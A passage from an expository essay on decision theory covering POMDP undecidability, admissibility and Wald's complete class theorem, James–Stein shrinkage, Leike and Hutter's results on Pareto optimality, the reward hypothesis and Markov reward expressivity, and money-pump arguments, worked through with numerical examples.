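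A proof assistant also can't check whether the model fits the world. TorchLean's proofs, for instance, don't cover the external simulators that supply its data. In the two-state problem, moving from state 1 is best only if the reward for staying in state 2 is at least 10/9, or about 1.11. Suppose the true reward is 1.05 but the table mistakenly lists 2. Staying in state 1 is then worth 10, and moving is worth only 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45. A verified proof that moving is best would still be valid for the table, but anyone who relied on it would lose reward. With the original rewards, moving is also worse than staying if the discount factor γ is below ½.

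### When the state is hidden

The model can also be wrong in assuming that the decision maker sees the state. In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and a person can listen before she opens one. Each time she listens, she hears a growl from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. If she starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears a growl on the left, her probability that it is on the left rises to 0.85. After a second growl on the left, it is about 0.97.

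A problem with hidden states is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Bellman's equation still holds if we replace states with beliefs, where a belief assigns a probability to each possible state. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so we can no longer compare every action at every belief.

If the number of steps is finite, a computer can still find the answer in principle. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, state the finite version of the partially observed problem as the question of whether any policy achieves a given total reward. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete. This means that it is PSPACE-hard, like finding a winning opening in Bodwin and Grossman's games, but that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve it given enough time.

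Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that probably nobody can carry out the best policy efficiently in every such problem, even after unlimited calculation beforehand.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every problem in finite time. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this for both discounted and undiscounted rewards in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. The question is undecidable even when the total reward is bounded, as in a version that Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, where only reaching a goal earns a reward. The cause is that nobody can say in advance how long a successful plan might need to be. The question is also undecidable when the decision maker observes nothing.

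Suppose we ask whether any policy reaches a goal with probability above ½. A computer can calculate the probability of success for every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. If some policy passes ½, it does so within a finite number of steps, so the search will eventually find a plan that works. If no policy passes ½, the search never ends, and because the question is undecidable, no algorithm can recognise every such case.

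For any set of axioms that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can list, there are also problems in which no policy passes ½ but the axioms can't prove it. If the axioms could prove this in every problem where it is true, a computer could search for plans and proofs at the same time, and one search would always finish. That would settle the question in every case, which is impossible because the question is undecidable. In a problem where the proof is missing, people could search forever without finding a better policy or being able to prove from those axioms that none exists.

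For undiscounted problems, even an approximate answer can't always be computed. As Fijalkow and colleagues explain, no algorithm can always tell a problem in which the best chance of reaching the goal is above ⅔ from one in which it is below ⅓. This is true even though a policy with finite memory can always come as close as we like to the best possible chance. An algorithm can still determine whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

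Discounting makes undecidability much less of a practical problem. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 2, everything after step 73 is worth less than 0.01, so we can calculate the best expected reward to that accuracy by considering only the first 73 steps. Considering more steps gives more accuracy, so we can eventually determine whether any policy earns at least 15, unless the best policy earns exactly 15. The calculation may still take far too long, because each finite problem is hard.

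Fijalkow and colleagues also identify a class of undiscounted problems in which approximation is possible. In these problems, someone who knows the current state can always work out the next one from her action and what she observes, so the number of states she considers possible never grows. The tiger problem belongs to this class because once she knows where the tiger is, she won't lose track of it. Their algorithm can approximate the best chance of reaching a goal to any accuracy, but their bound on its running time is triply exponential. For example, the triply exponential function 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) is 65,536 when n = 2 and about 10⁷⁷ when n = 3.

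## Rules that do worse whatever the truth turns out to be

We needed every number in the two-state problem to prove that a policy was best. In practice, the probabilities may be unknown, and people who have to choose together may disagree about them. We can still compare some options, because one can do better than another whatever the truth is.

Suppose a patient has one of two infections, and a doctor must choose a drug before she can find out which. The reward is the number of days of illness the drug prevents.

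| Drug | First infection | Second infection |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 |

A doctor who thinks the first infection is much more common will prefer A, and a colleague who thinks the opposite will prefer B. But neither should choose C, because D saves two more days whichever infection the patient has. They can agree to reject C without agreeing on a prior.

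### Risk, dominance and admissibility

Statisticians developed the theory of such comparisons. We will follow them in calling a policy a rule. They usually count losses instead of rewards, which only reverses the sign. As Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, define it, the risk of a rule in a given state is its expected loss in that state. If there are finitely many possible observations and the rule doesn't randomise, the risk is

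r(θ, δ) = Σ P(x | θ) × L(θ, δ(x)),

where θ is the state, δ is the rule, δ(x) is the action it gives after observation x, and L is the loss. The sum is over the possible observations. It uses the probability of each observation in a given state, but not the probability of the state itself, so it needs no prior.

For example, suppose the doctor has a test that identifies the infection correctly 80% of the time. If she gives A when the test indicates the first infection and B when it indicates the second, she saves 0.8 × 10 = 8 days on average, whichever infection the patient has.

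One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it. Following the test dominates D, so D is inadmissible if the test is available. From now on, we assume the test isn't available.

C would be a bad choice even if D didn't exist. Neither A nor B dominates it, since each saves fewer days than C against one of the infections. But a doctor who tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B saves 5 days on average whichever infection the patient has, which is more than C's 4. A search for dominating rules therefore has to include mixtures.

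D is admissible. If the first infection has probability p, A saves 10p days on average, B saves 10(1 − p) and D saves 6, so D maximises expected reward when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that dominated D would save more than 6 days on average at p = ½, but A and B save 5, C saves 4, and no mixture saves more than the best drug in it, so no rule dominates D. C never maximises expected reward, because whatever p is, at least one of A and B saves 5 days or more on average.

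### The set of attainable payoffs

We can plot the drugs on a graph, with days saved against the first infection on the horizontal axis and days saved against the second on the vertical axis. A is at (10, 0), B is at (0, 10), and C and D are on the diagonal at (4, 4) and (6, 6). Mixing two drugs gives a point on the straight line between them, and all the mixtures fill a four-sided figure with corners at A, D, B and C.

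A point is inadmissible if the figure contains another point that is higher and no further left, or further right and no lower. The admissible rules are therefore on the two upper-right edges, from B to D and from D to A.

On this graph, all points with the same expected reward under a given prior lie on a straight line. The line slopes down at 45 degrees when p = ½ and gets steeper as p rises. To find the best rule for a prior, we slide its line up and to the right until it is about to leave the figure. At p = ½ the line last touches the figure at D, and at p = 0.6 it last touches along the whole edge from D to A. C is never the last point it touches, whatever the prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes the same geometry in terms of losses, so its admissible rules are on the lower boundary.

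### Testing for dominance with a linear program

A graph is no use with 50 states, but a linear program can do the same job. To test C, we give the four drugs weights a, b, c and d, which are at least 0 and add up to 1. We then make s₁ + s₂ as large as possible, where s₁ and s₂ are also at least 0 and

- 10a + 4c + 6d = 4 + s₁ (first infection)
- 10b + 4c + 6d = 4 + s₂ (second infection)

The left-hand sides are the days the mixture saves, and s₁ and s₂ are its advantages over C. If the largest possible value of s₁ + s₂ is above 0, some mixture dominates C. Here, putting all the weight on D makes both advantages 2, for a total of 4.

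To test D, we replace 4 + s₁ and 4 + s₂ with 6 + s₁ and 6 + s₂. Adding the two equations then gives

10a + 10b + 8c + 12d = 12 + s₁ + s₂.

The left-hand side can't be more than 12, because the weights add up to 1. So s₁ + s₂ can't be more than 0, and nothing dominates D.

Adding the equations with equal weights amounts to treating the two infections as equally likely. The proof that D is admissible therefore also gives a prior under which D maximises expected reward. We can find such a prior for every admissible rule if there are finitely many states and finitely many rules to mix. The dual of the linear program gives a weight for each state, and scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the prior.

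### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald proved more general results of this kind in the 1940s. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by one inside it. It is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it is at least as good in every state. Wald's complete class theorem gives conditions under which the rules that maximise expected reward under some prior form a complete or essentially complete class.

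With finitely many states, we can prove in four steps that every admissible rule maximises expected reward under some prior:

1. The set of attainable payoffs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because people can mix rules.
2. Take an admissible rule, and consider all the payoffs that would be better than its own in every state. On the graph, they fill the quadrant above it and to its right. This quadrant is also convex, and it contains no attainable payoff, because any rule with such a payoff would dominate the admissible one.
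3. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. (With three states it is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane.) The line gives each state a weight, so that the weighted total of the payoffs is at least as high everywhere in the quadrant as anywhere in the attainable set.
4. No weight can be negative, because the quadrant extends for ever in every state's direction, and a negative weight would make some totals in it as low as we like. The weights aren't all zero either, so we can scale them to add up to 1, which makes them a prior. The admissible rule is at the corner of the quadrant, so no attainable rule has a higher expected reward under this prior.

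Conversely, a rule that maximises expected reward under a prior is admissible if the prior gives every state a positive probability, since any rule that dominated it would have a higher expected reward. But a doctor who is certain that the patient has the first infection expects the same reward from A as from a drug that saves 10 days against the first infection and 3 against the second, so she might choose A even though the other drug dominates it.

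Infinitely many states require further conditions. One of Wald's theorems, as Duanmu and Roy state it, requires that the possible states form a bounded region that includes its edges, and that the losses and the probabilities of the observations vary continuously. The set of actions must also be compact, which roughly means that finitely many of them come close to all the others in every state, and each prior must have only one best rule. Under these conditions, every rule that maximises expected reward under a prior is admissible, and these rules form an essentially complete class.

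Other versions of the theorem use different conditions. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires continuous risk functions and a set of attainable risks that includes its lower edge, and *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how Lucien Le Cam removed several of Wald's restrictions. Some condition is necessary, because the theorem fails in an example from Duanmu and Roy that has only one state. In that example, someone can choose any loss above 0 and up to 1. Half of any loss she chooses would be better, so no rule is admissible.

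### Consequences for alternatives to maximisation

In a problem with finitely many states, the theorem implies that any policy proposed as an alternative either maximises expected reward under some prior or is inadmissible. For example, a cautious doctor who chooses the drug with the best worst case picks D, and so does a maximiser who thinks the two infections are equally likely.

But the prior that fits a rule's choices can change from one problem to the next. Suppose a second patient has the same infection as the first patient and can take only D or a new drug, E, which saves 20 days against the first infection and 5 against the second. The cautious doctor chooses D again, because it saves at least 6 days, while E might save only 5. A maximiser would choose D for the first patient only if p was between 0.4 and 0.6, and for the second only if p was at most 1/15, so no single prior fits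 both choices.

Because of this inconsistency, the cautious doctor saves fewer days than she could. She saves 12 days in total by giving D to both patients. Giving B to the first patient and E to the second would save 0 + 20 = 20 days if they had the first infection and 10 + 5 = 15 if they had the second. Her pair of choices does worse whichever infection they have, even though neither choice is inadmissible on its own. She could avoid this by applying her rule to the total for both patients.

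The theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and many admissible rules are poor. Suppose someone has to estimate a temperature and always guesses 7 degrees without looking at the thermometer. Her rule is admissible if the loss is squared error and the thermometer's errors are normally distributed, because only someone who always guesses 7 has no expected loss when the temperature is 7.

The theorem also takes the reward as given, whereas some derivations of maximisation from axioms construct it from a person's preferences. Suppose the first few days saved matter most, and the reward is the square root of the number of days. C is then worth 2 against either infection, while tossing a coin between A and B averages only √10/2, or about 1.6. The mixture no longer dominates C, although D still does. A single drug with fixed results that dominates another still dominates it after any change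 of scale that preserves the order of outcomes, but a mixture may not.

The theorem also doesn't account for how much computation a rule takes. Duanmu and Roy recommend eliminating dominated rules, "computational issues notwithstanding", but a dominated rule can still be the better choice if it is quicker to compute.

### Stein's result

The best-known case of an inadmissible rule comes from statistics. Suppose we want to estimate ten unrelated quantities and have measured each of them once, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The loss is the sum of the ten squared errors in our estimates. The obvious rule is to use each measurement as the estimate of its quantity. The expected loss is then 1 per quantity and 10 in total, whatever the true values are.

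By 1951, several statisticians had proved that this rule is admissible for a single quantity. Brown and Zhao (2012) report in *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* that statisticians had firmly conjectured that it was admissible for any number of quantities. But Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that it is admissible for one or two quantities and inadmissible for three or more. Brown and Zhao report that Erich Lehmann, who had worked on the same question, was "stunned with disbelief". Stein had also been convinced that the rule was admissible, until discussions with John Tukey and Herbert Robbins helped change his mind.

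Five years later, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule that dominates the usual one. For p quantities, the James–Stein estimate is

(1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) X,

where X is the list of measurements and ‖X‖² is the sum of their squares. If ten measurements have squares that add up to 20, the factor is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, so we estimate each quantity as 60% of its measurement.

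The expected loss of this rule is

p − (p − 2)² × E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)],

where E means the expected value and K is a random whole number, drawn from a Poisson distribution whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. The part after the minus sign is always positive, so the expected loss is always below p. If all the true values are 0, K is always 0, and the expected loss is p − (p − 2) = 2 for any p of at least 3.

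| True value of each of the ten quantities | Expected loss, usual rule | Expected loss, James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |

Shrinking helps because measurement errors spread the measurements out. The squares of ten measurements add up, on average, to 10 more than the squares of the true values. Brown and Zhao explain geometrically why the improvement starts at three quantities. If we treat the true values as a point in p-dimensional space, the error has one component along the line from zero to that point and p − 1 components at right angles to it. The components at right angles push the measurements further from zero, and based on these alone we would use p − 1 in the formula. But the rule shrinks the measurements more when they are closer to zero, so it shrinks them most when the error along the line has already moved them too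 close. Allowing for this reduces the best constant from p − 1 to p − 2, which is 0 for two quantities.

We could shrink the measurements towards any fixed point, not just zero, and the resulting rule would also dominate the usual one, with its largest gains near that point. James and Stein noted that their rule is itself inadmissible. With ten measurements, its factor is negative if their squares add up to less than 8, and replacing negative factors with 0 gives a better rule.

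### Who gains from shrinking

The James–Stein rule reduces the total expected loss, but it can make the estimate of a particular quantity much worse. Stein considered a case in which one true value is large and all the others are 0. If there are 100 quantities and the large one is 10, shrinking lowers the total expected loss from 100 to about 50, but raises the expected squared error for the large quantity from 1 to about 25. Someone who cared only about that quantity would do better to use its own measurement.

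*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* illustrates this with partly artificial data on 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. The task was to predict each player's batting average for the rest of the season from his first 90 attempts. A version of the rule that needs at least four quantities and shrinks estimates towards the group average cut the total squared error from 0.0425 to 0.0218. In 1,000 simulations based on the same players, shrinking gave worse estimates for the two best players and the two worst. Roberto Clemente was one of these four, and his typical error rose from 0.049 to 0.077. A baseball fan would have known from earlier seasons that he was exceptional.

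The result also depends on how error is measured. Stein thought that little or no improvement might be possible if the loss was the largest single error instead of the sum of squared errors. But the errors don't have to be normally distributed, and James and Stein extended the result to some losses that grow more slowly than the squared error.

### Why Stein's result does not contradict Wald's

Stein's problem doesn't meet the conditions of Wald's theorem, because the true values can be any numbers, so the set of possible values isn't bounded. The usual rule also doesn't maximise expected reward under any prior. Suppose someone's prior for each quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V. She minimises her expected loss by multiplying each measurement by V/(V + 1), which is 0.5 when V = 1 and 0.99 when V = 99. This factor gets closer to 1 as V grows but never reaches it.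 To get exactly 1, she would have to spread her prior evenly over all numbers, and its total probability would then be infinite instead of 1.

The usual rule is therefore only a limit of rules that maximise expected reward. Such limits can be admissible, as the usual rule is for one or two quantities, but Stein showed that they need not be. He improved on a rule that statisticians had long used, not on a maximiser with a genuine prior. The maximiser with V = 1, for example, is admissible. Her expected loss for ten quantities is 5 if her prior is right, but if the true values are all 10, it is 252.5, compared with 9.9 for the James–Stein rule.

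The James–Stein rule comes close to maximisation even when V is unknown. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* considers 20 quantities drawn from a normal distribution with variance V = 1. The expected loss is 10 for someone who knows that distribution, 20 for the usual rule, and 11.5 for the version of James–Stein that shrinks towards the average.

The James–Stein rule's advantage over the usual rule falls towards 0 as the true values grow, so it doesn't win by any fixed amount in every state. Duanmu and Roy call a rule extended admissible if no rival beats it everywhere by a fixed amount. The usual rule meets this weaker standard for any number of quantities. They prove that a rule with finite risk is extended admissible exactly when its expected loss under some prior is within an infinitesimal of the best possible. Their proof doesn't require any of Wald's conditions, but it uses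 an extended number system in which infinitesimals exist and a prior can be spread evenly over an infinitely long interval.

Statisticians believed the usual rule was admissible partly because the one-dimensional arguments seemed to generalise. In 1939, Wald offered a proof for a related problem with one unknown quantity. James and Stein found his proof unconvincing, though they knew of no counterexample. They added that the argument looks almost as plausible in higher dimensions, where its conclusion is false.

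### When the test excludes everything or nothing

In some problems no rule is admissible. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) studies forecasters who assign probabilities to each new observation and are scored by their long-run average loss per step. Suppose a forecaster's average loss is above 0 when some process μ generates the data. If she averages her probabilities with those that μ implies, her average loss under μ falls to 0. Under every other process, the change adds at most a fixed amount to her total loss, so her long-run average does not rise. The new forecaster therefore dominates the old one. Unless some forecaster has no loss under any process in the set, every forecaster can be dominated in this way.

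Adding possible states makes dominance rarer, so dominance can also fail to exclude any rule. Suppose the patient might have a third infection, against which C saves 7 days and the other drugs save none. C is then admissible, because any doctor who sometimes gives another drug saves fewer days against that infection.

The same problem arises for AIXI, which maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy dominates it, and treats Pareto optimality as necessary for an optimal agent. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments.

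Suppose someone claims that a rival policy dominates a given one. The two must choose different actions after some history that both could reach. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that produces this history and bases all later rewards on the first action after it. If that action is the one the given policy would take, the reward is 1 at every later step, and otherwise it is 0. The rival earns less in this environment, so it doesn't dominate the given policy.

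Leike and Hutter's environment needs to store only one history and one action. It doesn't have to run any policy, unlike the machine built to defeat a given rule, so a computer can run it even if the policy it favours is uncomputable. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments. Leike and Hutter proved the result for deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it for all policies.

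Requiring a policy to maximise expected reward under some prior also rules out few policies. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which a maximiser follows that policy, almost regardless of how badly the policy does. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then never gives reward again. While the agent follows the policy, it can't observe any evidence against being in this environment.

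Suppose the prior gives this environment ten times as much weight as the ordinary alternatives. If rewards are between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so the agent will keep to the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1. An agent predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s could keep following a policy that gets only a third of its predictions right, even though random guessing would get half of them right.

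Leike and Hutter call such priors unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one. They report that Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily different universal computers can simulate each other, and failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. The doctor can reject C without such a definition, because she has medical reasons to leave out a third infection that only C can treat.

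## Whether every reasonable rule is reward maximisation under another description

Leike and Hutter turned computable policies into reward maximisers by choosing a prior to suit each one. Choosing a reward to suit a policy is even easier. If the reward is 1 for every action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other, the policy maximises reward. For example, someone who always leaves her umbrella at home maximises a reward of 1 for each day she leaves it there and 0 for each day she takes it.

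So every rule maximises something, but this doesn't help us choose one. A more interesting claim is that anyone with consistent preferences acts as if she were maximising the expected value of a single quantity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem of this kind.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four axioms:

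- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C, is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p, and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

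Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The umbrella problem shows how the proof works. We give the best outcome, a dry walk with free hands, a utility of 1, and the worst, a soaking, a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two is as good as a walk with the umbrella. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the dry walk, the umbrella walk has a utility of 0.7. By independence, we can replace the umbrella walk with this gamble in any lottery without making the lottery better or worse. Every lottery is therefore equivalent to a gamble between the dry walk and a soaking, and she prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the dry walk. That chance is the lottery's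 expected utility. When the chance of rain is 20%, leaving the umbrella gives 0.8 and taking it gives 0.7, so she leaves it.

### Describing a choice and recommending one

The theorem starts from a person's preferences and produces a utility function. It gives her no reason to maximise a reward that came from somewhere else, such as money or points in a game. Kelly's gambler maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth rather than her expected wealth.

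The cautious person with the poor forecaster takes his umbrella after a "rainy" forecast, although this earns 7 and leaving it would earn 8 on average. We could describe him as a maximiser who counts a soaking as −10 instead of 0, because leaving the umbrella would then be worth only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. But by the original reward, he still earns 1 less on average than he would by leaving it.

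Sometimes no such description exists. Suppose he refuses any risk of a soaking, however small. If we count a soaking as −1,000,000, a maximiser would still leave the umbrella at home when the chance of rain was one in a billion. Any other finite penalty has the same problem. His preferences violate continuity, because he prefers a dry walk without the umbrella to a walk with it, but any risk of a soaking reverses that preference. The theorem therefore excludes some ways of choosing, unlike the claim that every rule maximises something.

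### Rewards that arrive over time

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from reinforcement learning, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward that arrives step by step.

Bowling and colleagues applied the theorem to histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If someone's preferences among lotteries over histories satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility. We can then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating such a reward may require remembering everything that has happened, whereas researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

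To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same step t could come before either of two futures, A and B. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, which is the same for all pairs of futures. In terms of utility,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

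The axiom doesn't mention utility. When γ(t) = 1, it requires her to be indifferent between two coin tosses, one that gives either "t, then A" or B, and one that gives either "t, then B" or A. She goes through t half the time in both, so the only difference is whether t delays A or B.

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and give it a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

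The utility of a history is therefore an immediate reward, u(t), plus the discounted utility of the rest. If γ is the same for every step, this is the usual discounted total. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount function of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward.

So for Markov rewards, the hypothesis is true of goals that satisfy the five axioms and false of other goals. This conclusion depends on how Bowling and colleagues interpret the hypothesis, including their assumption that a goal is a set of preferences about histories. If the preferences belong to a designer who wants a machine to pursue her goal, the theorem establishes when a suitable reward exists, but not that the reward she wrote is suitable.

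### A task that no reward expresses

Suppose a driver spends half her time in each of two towns, no matter how she drives. Her task is to drive on the same side of the road in both, and either side will do. We want a reward that depends only on the town and the side, and that makes the two matching policies optimal and the other two worse.

Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for driving on the left and right in the first town, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second.

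| Policy | Reward from one visit to each town |
|---|---|
| Left in both | L₁ + L₂ |
| Right in both | R₁ + R₂ |
| Left, then right | L₁ + R₂ |
| Right, then left | R₁ + L₂ |

The rewards of the two matching policies add up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, and so do those of the two mismatched ones. If both matching policies are optimal and earn M, the mismatched policies together earn 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns M and is also optimal. Therefore, no such reward can express the task.

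It doesn't help to relax the requirement so that the matching policies only have to beat the mismatched ones and don't have to tie with each other. Their total would still have to be higher than the mismatched policies' total, but the two totals are always equal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved the same result for the opposite task, taking a different action in each state. They also give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. Equal visits simplify the arithmetic but aren't essential, because Bellman's equation implies that if left and right are both optimal in each town, every combination of them is optimal too.

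The driver's task violates the fifth axiom. In the second town, she prefers to drive on whichever side she used in the first. Changing the first step therefore reverses her preference, but the axiom allows such a change only to weaken or remove a preference.

The driver could solve the problem by remembering which side she used last. If the state includes that side, a reward of 1 for matching it expresses the task. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolved the original counterexample by changing the state in a similar way. The result therefore shows a limit on what rewards can express when they depend on a given description of the state. It doesn't show that maximisation is the wrong rule for the driver.

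Abel and colleagues also describe a less interesting kind of task that no reward can express, where the policies to be separated differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies in the two-state problem that never leave state 1 are an example.

### Deciding which tasks a reward can express

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a task and a fully specified environment as input. It either returns a Markov reward that expresses the task or correctly reports that none exists. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of fixed-length histories.

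For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later actions less. A policy's value is the sum of each count times its reward, so any comparison of two policies is a linear constraint on the unknown rewards. A linear program then searches for rewards that make all the acceptable policies equally good, and better by the largest possible margin ε than every unacceptable policy that differs from one of them in exactly one state. If the largest possible ε is 0, no rewards meet both conditions.

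Comparing neighbours is enough because, by the policy improvement theorem, any policy that isn't optimal can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. If an unacceptable policy were optimal, such a series would lead to it from an acceptable policy. At some step, the series would move from an acceptable policy to a better but unacceptable neighbour, which the constraints rule out. With 100 states, ten actions and one acceptable policy, there are 900 neighbours to check instead of nearly 10¹⁰⁰ other policies.

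The algorithm runs in polynomial time if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem with only finitely many reward values is NP-hard, so it probably has no efficient solution. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

In one experiment, sets of acceptable policies were drawn at random in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition tested, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that no reward can express can therefore arise without being specially constructed, though sets drawn at random may not resemble the tasks people care about.

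### Money pumps

A common argument for the axioms is that an agent whose preferences violate them will suffer avoidable losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't establish this, because it isn't about losses. Wald's theorem is about dominance, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences rather than deriving them.

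The usual argument for the axioms is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off even though her preferences allow or require each trade. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

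Suppose she will pay 10 cents to exchange any cup for one she prefers. She starts with the one-lump cup and pays to exchange it for the three-lump cup, then that for the two-lump cup, then that for the one-lump cup. She has her original cup back and is 30 cents poorer.

She could avoid this by looking ahead and refusing the first trade. But *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump that works on people who do look ahead. One such pump consists of three offers, each of which ends the dealing if she accepts it:

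1. Pay 10 cents to keep the cup with one lump.
2. Exchange it for a cup with two lumps.
3. Exchange it for a cup with three lumps.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps her one-lump cup without paying. But she knows she would accept the third, because she prefers three lumps to one. Refusing the second would therefore leave her with three lumps, and she prefers two, so she would accept the second as well. Refusing the first would then leave her with two lumps, so she pays 10 cents to keep one if she prefers one lump to two by more than that amount.

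Perhaps nobody will ever offer her these trades. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this doesn't matter, because the loss is only a symptom of the problem with her preferences. Whichever cup she chooses, she would prefer another, so her preferences can't settle her choice even if nobody tries to exploit her.

### Risk aversion and independence

Ordinary caution about money violates none of the axioms. Someone whose utility is the square root of her wealth turns down fair bets and still maximises expected utility. The axioms conflict instead with forms of caution that depend on the whole spread of possible results.

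One example is the rule that scores each option by its average reward minus three times its variance. A free lottery ticket with a 10% chance of 10 has an average of 1 and a variance of 9, so it scores −26. Someone who follows this rule would rather have nothing than the ticket, even though the ticket can't leave her worse off. This violates independence, because she prefers 10 to nothing but doesn't prefer a 10% chance of 10 to nothing.

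Variance penalties can also require memory. In a case from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose both values of the first reward are equally likely, and the score is the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 then scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total 1 every time and scores 1. An agent that can't remember the first reward can't do this unless that reward is added to the state.

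The economist Maurice Allais posed a more serious challenge to independence. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. In each choice, both options give the same result in 89% of cases, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The choices are otherwise identical, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites this paradox as a reason to doubt that a reward can capture every goal.

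The philosopher Lara Buchak defends such choices with a theory in which people may give extra weight to worse results. The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst result plus each increase in utility from one result to the next better one, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that better result. Suppose the function squares the chance, and that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million is then worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. In the second choice, the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so the theory ranks the options in both choices as Allais described.

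The standard reply is a money pump. Suppose a wheel gives her $1 million with probability 0.89, and otherwise lets her choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the wheel spins, she prefers the plan of taking the million, which is worth 1 to her, to the plan of gambling, which is worth 0.9901. But if she gets the choice, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would take it. Because she foresees this, she would pay a small fee in advance to have the gamble removed. She then ends up with $1 million minus the fee, when she could have had the full million by always taking it.

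She can avoid the fee by making a plan and keeping to it, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. But if she gets to choose after the wheel is spun, she has to take the million even though she would rather gamble. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. His opponents hold that if she had good reasons to make a plan, the plan is itself a reason to follow it. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't face this conflict, because independence makes the later choice agree with the plan.

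### Several goals at once

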